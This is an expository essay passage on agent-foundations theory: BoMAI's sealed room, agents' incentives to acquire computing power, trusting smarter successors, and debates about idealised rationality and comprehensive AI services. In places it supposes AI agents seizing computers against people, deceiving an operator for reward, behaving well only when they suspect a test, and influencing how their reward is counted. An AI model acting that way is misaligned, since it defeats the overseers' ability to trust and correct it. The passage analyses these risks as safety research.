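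According to the theorem, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless hypotheses approaches 1 as β approaches 0. This assumes that every sufficiently accurate but harmful hypothesis needs more memory than the truth. The evidence for this assumption is indirect. Among the better programs on a public leaderboard of reinforcement learning tasks, those for larger environments used more memory. The guarantee is also weak for a safety measure, because the theorem gives no time by which BoMAI will have lost its incentive to seek outside power.

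Cohen and colleagues call BoMAI "not remotely tractable", since it has to simulate the whole world along with many alternatives. A real system could still use the sealed room and the short episodes, and the reason they remove the motive to seek outside power doesn't depend on how much computation the system can do. But a real system might have wrong beliefs about the room and the episodes, because the proof covers only an ideal learner in the long run. BoMAI may also deceive its operator within an episode, since a convincing answer earns reward even if it is wrong.

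### Acquiring more computing power

Assuming unlimited computation leaves out some motives that a bounded agent would have, such as wanting faster computers to make better decisions. AIXI already makes every calculation it could use, so a faster computer wouldn't improve its decisions. It might still seize computers for other reasons, for instance to stop people from using them against it.

The courier would benefit from a faster computer. Its 10-minute calculation saves an average of 6.8 minutes of driving, so it isn't worth doing. On a computer five times as fast, the calculation would take 2 minutes and save 4.8 minutes overall. If a minute is worth £1, the courier should pay up to £4.80 per trip for the faster machine. Hibbard argues more generally in *Self-Modeling Agents Evolving in Our Finite Universe* (2014) that an agent with limited resources has to approximate the best decision,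 and will act to get more resources because they would improve the approximation.

The courier can't judge what a faster computer is worth by working out what it would decide with one, because it would need that computer to do so, and the environment would keep changing while it tried. Hibbard proposes that the agent learn the value of extra computation from experience. His "self-modeling agent" records how much utility followed each of its past actions and uses this record to predict the utility that will follow each action open to it now. If actions that gained computing power led to better results, it learns to expect the same again. Similarly, in chess, Ferreira found a rough relation between how many moves ahead a program searches and its playing strength, which lets people estimate how good an improved program will be before they build it.

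This incentive has limits. Doubling the speed of the courier's faster computer would save only one more minute per trip, and the calculation could never save more than 6.8 minutes per trip, however fast the computer. The incentive also depends on the agent's goal. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow imagines an agent whose only aim is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources would just delay the delivery. Hibbard's argument applies best to agents with long or open-ended tasks, for which the benefits of new hardware can be many times greater than the time and resources spent getting it.

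### Trusting a smarter successor

An agent that wants more computing power may build a successor, and then it has to decide whether to trust it. The agent can't do this by simulating the successor exactly if the successor is more capable. Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play as well as Deep Blue. Yet a weak player can confidently expect Deep Blue to win, because that requires knowing only its goal and how well it plays. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent has to approve its successor by general reasoning of this sort, without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

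He and Marcello Herreshoff tried to formalise this in 2013. Their agents use logic and can search for proofs without limit. Suppose the courier wants to build a successor that acts only after proving its action safe. Before building it, the courier would like to prove that whatever the successor proves is true. But Löb's theorem, which also led an agent to take $5 instead of $10, rules out a general proof of this if both use the same system of logic. The courier would have to either prove each of the successor's actions safe in advance, which is the detailed prediction it wanted to avoid, or give the successor a weaker logic than its own. If every agent did the latter, their reasoning would get weaker with each generation.

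Hibbard thinks real agents can avoid this problem because the universe is finite. By one estimate, it can hold no more than 10^120 bits of information. An agent in such a world doesn't need a theory of infinitely many numbers, and a theory about a finite number of objects can in principle settle every question by checking cases. But even a 300-bit memory has as many possible states as the flood table for 300 stretches of road had entries, which is far too many to check one by one. Hibbard's solution therefore removes the logical obstacle by assuming a computation that a bounded agent usually couldn't finish. He expects inaccurate models, limited memory and limited speed to cause more serious problems than logic does.

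The obstacle could also arise only because the agents rely on proofs. People trust colleagues, doctors and bridges on much weaker grounds, and Yudkowsky accepts that agents who reason with probabilities might not face it. He asks those who think so to show how such an agent would decide. The agent could start with a successor's track record, but that record would also be excellent if the successor behaved well only when it suspected a test. Bounded agents therefore face the problem of trust as unbounded agents do, though perhaps not this obstacle.

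### Is rationality more like momentum or fitness?

All this work assumes that ideal agents resemble real ones closely enough to be worth studying. Richard Ngo questioned this assumption using the phrase "realism about rationality", which *Something like realism about rationality* dates to September 2018. He compared momentum with evolutionary fitness. Physicists can define momentum with a short equation, but biologists can't do the same for an animal's fitness, because it depends on the animal's whole body, genes and surroundings. A "realist", in Ngo's sense, expects rationality to be like momentum, but Ngo thought it was more like fitness.

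Ngo later suggested that perfect rationality might tell us as little about real minds as "perfect fitness" tells biologists about real animals. One animal can be fitter than another, but a perfectly fit animal would presumably live forever and have infinitely many offspring. The history of chess gives his view some support. In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, he observes that AI systems solved chess and other "grand challenges" with much less generality than people had expected. Shannon's ideal led to better chess programs, but people learned little from them about intelligence in general.

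Abram Demski, one of the MIRI researchers whose work Ngo had in mind, answered that he too thinks rationality is more like fitness. Biologists can't write down an animal's fitness, yet they would be much worse off without the theory of evolution. He also cited logical induction as research that starts with an ideal and moves towards agents with limits, which answers the charge that such research is only about perfection. But a logical inductor may take longer to reach good beliefs than any real agent has, so this research has not yet reached agents with realistic limits.

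The dispute has since shifted to whether theories of agency need experimental evidence. In *Agent foundations*, Alex_Altair (2025) defends theoretical work on agents that involves no experiments, comparing it to the early theory of computation. One critic replied that computation may be an unusually tidy subject, that most elegant mathematics never finds a use, and that theories of agency can be tested on humans and language models. Another reader countered that Turing machines and information theory came from this kind of thinking, and that most experiments also lead nowhere. Alex_Altair intends to apply theory to real systems, but only once he has a theory that makes strong claims.

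Cole Wyeth had expected language models to imitate Solomonoff's ideal predictor reasonably well without extra training, and an experiment later suggested that they do. He calls the connection between the theory and this result very loose. The result is also about prediction, while the claims about reward and computing power are about action. AIXI's guarantees about action are much weaker than Solomonoff's about prediction.

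In the same discussion, Ngo wrote that he had changed his position dramatically and now held something very close to the view he once criticised. His change of mind doesn't weaken his earlier arguments, but readers can no longer rely on his authority to support them.

### Powerful AI without a single agent

Eric Drexler's objection would hold even if the theory of ideal agents were correct. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argues that people could get superhuman abilities from a collection of specialised systems, which he calls comprehensive AI services, without building one general agent. A courier company might buy routes from one service and flood forecasts from another, and pay a third to check the resulting plans for dangers. Each service would do its own task without having the company's success as its goal.

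Drexler also rejects the assumption that several rational agents working together must form one larger agent. There is no standard way to combine their utility functions into one. The agents may even work against one another. For example, the third service tries to find fault with the first one's routes, and the customer benefits from the conflict.

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit reached a different conclusion about groups of people. We can often predict what a state or a company will do by treating it as an agent with its own goals, even when political parties fight each other within the state or departments compete for money within the company. So a collection of AI services could become an agent without anyone intending it, depending on how its parts fit together.

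Developers have also built more than narrow services. The agents in BAITBENCH, for example, were general-purpose language models. Such systems are still very different from an agent with one lasting utility function, and Drexler can reply that companies could choose to build other kinds of systems.

If they did, the argument about reward would apply to each service separately. A route-finding service scored on each route would, much like BoMAI, have little use for power over the world if its task ended and its score became final before it could affect anything else. But if the company rewarded it for the total number of parcels delivered over a year, it would have a reason to plan beyond the next route and to influence how the company counts parcels.
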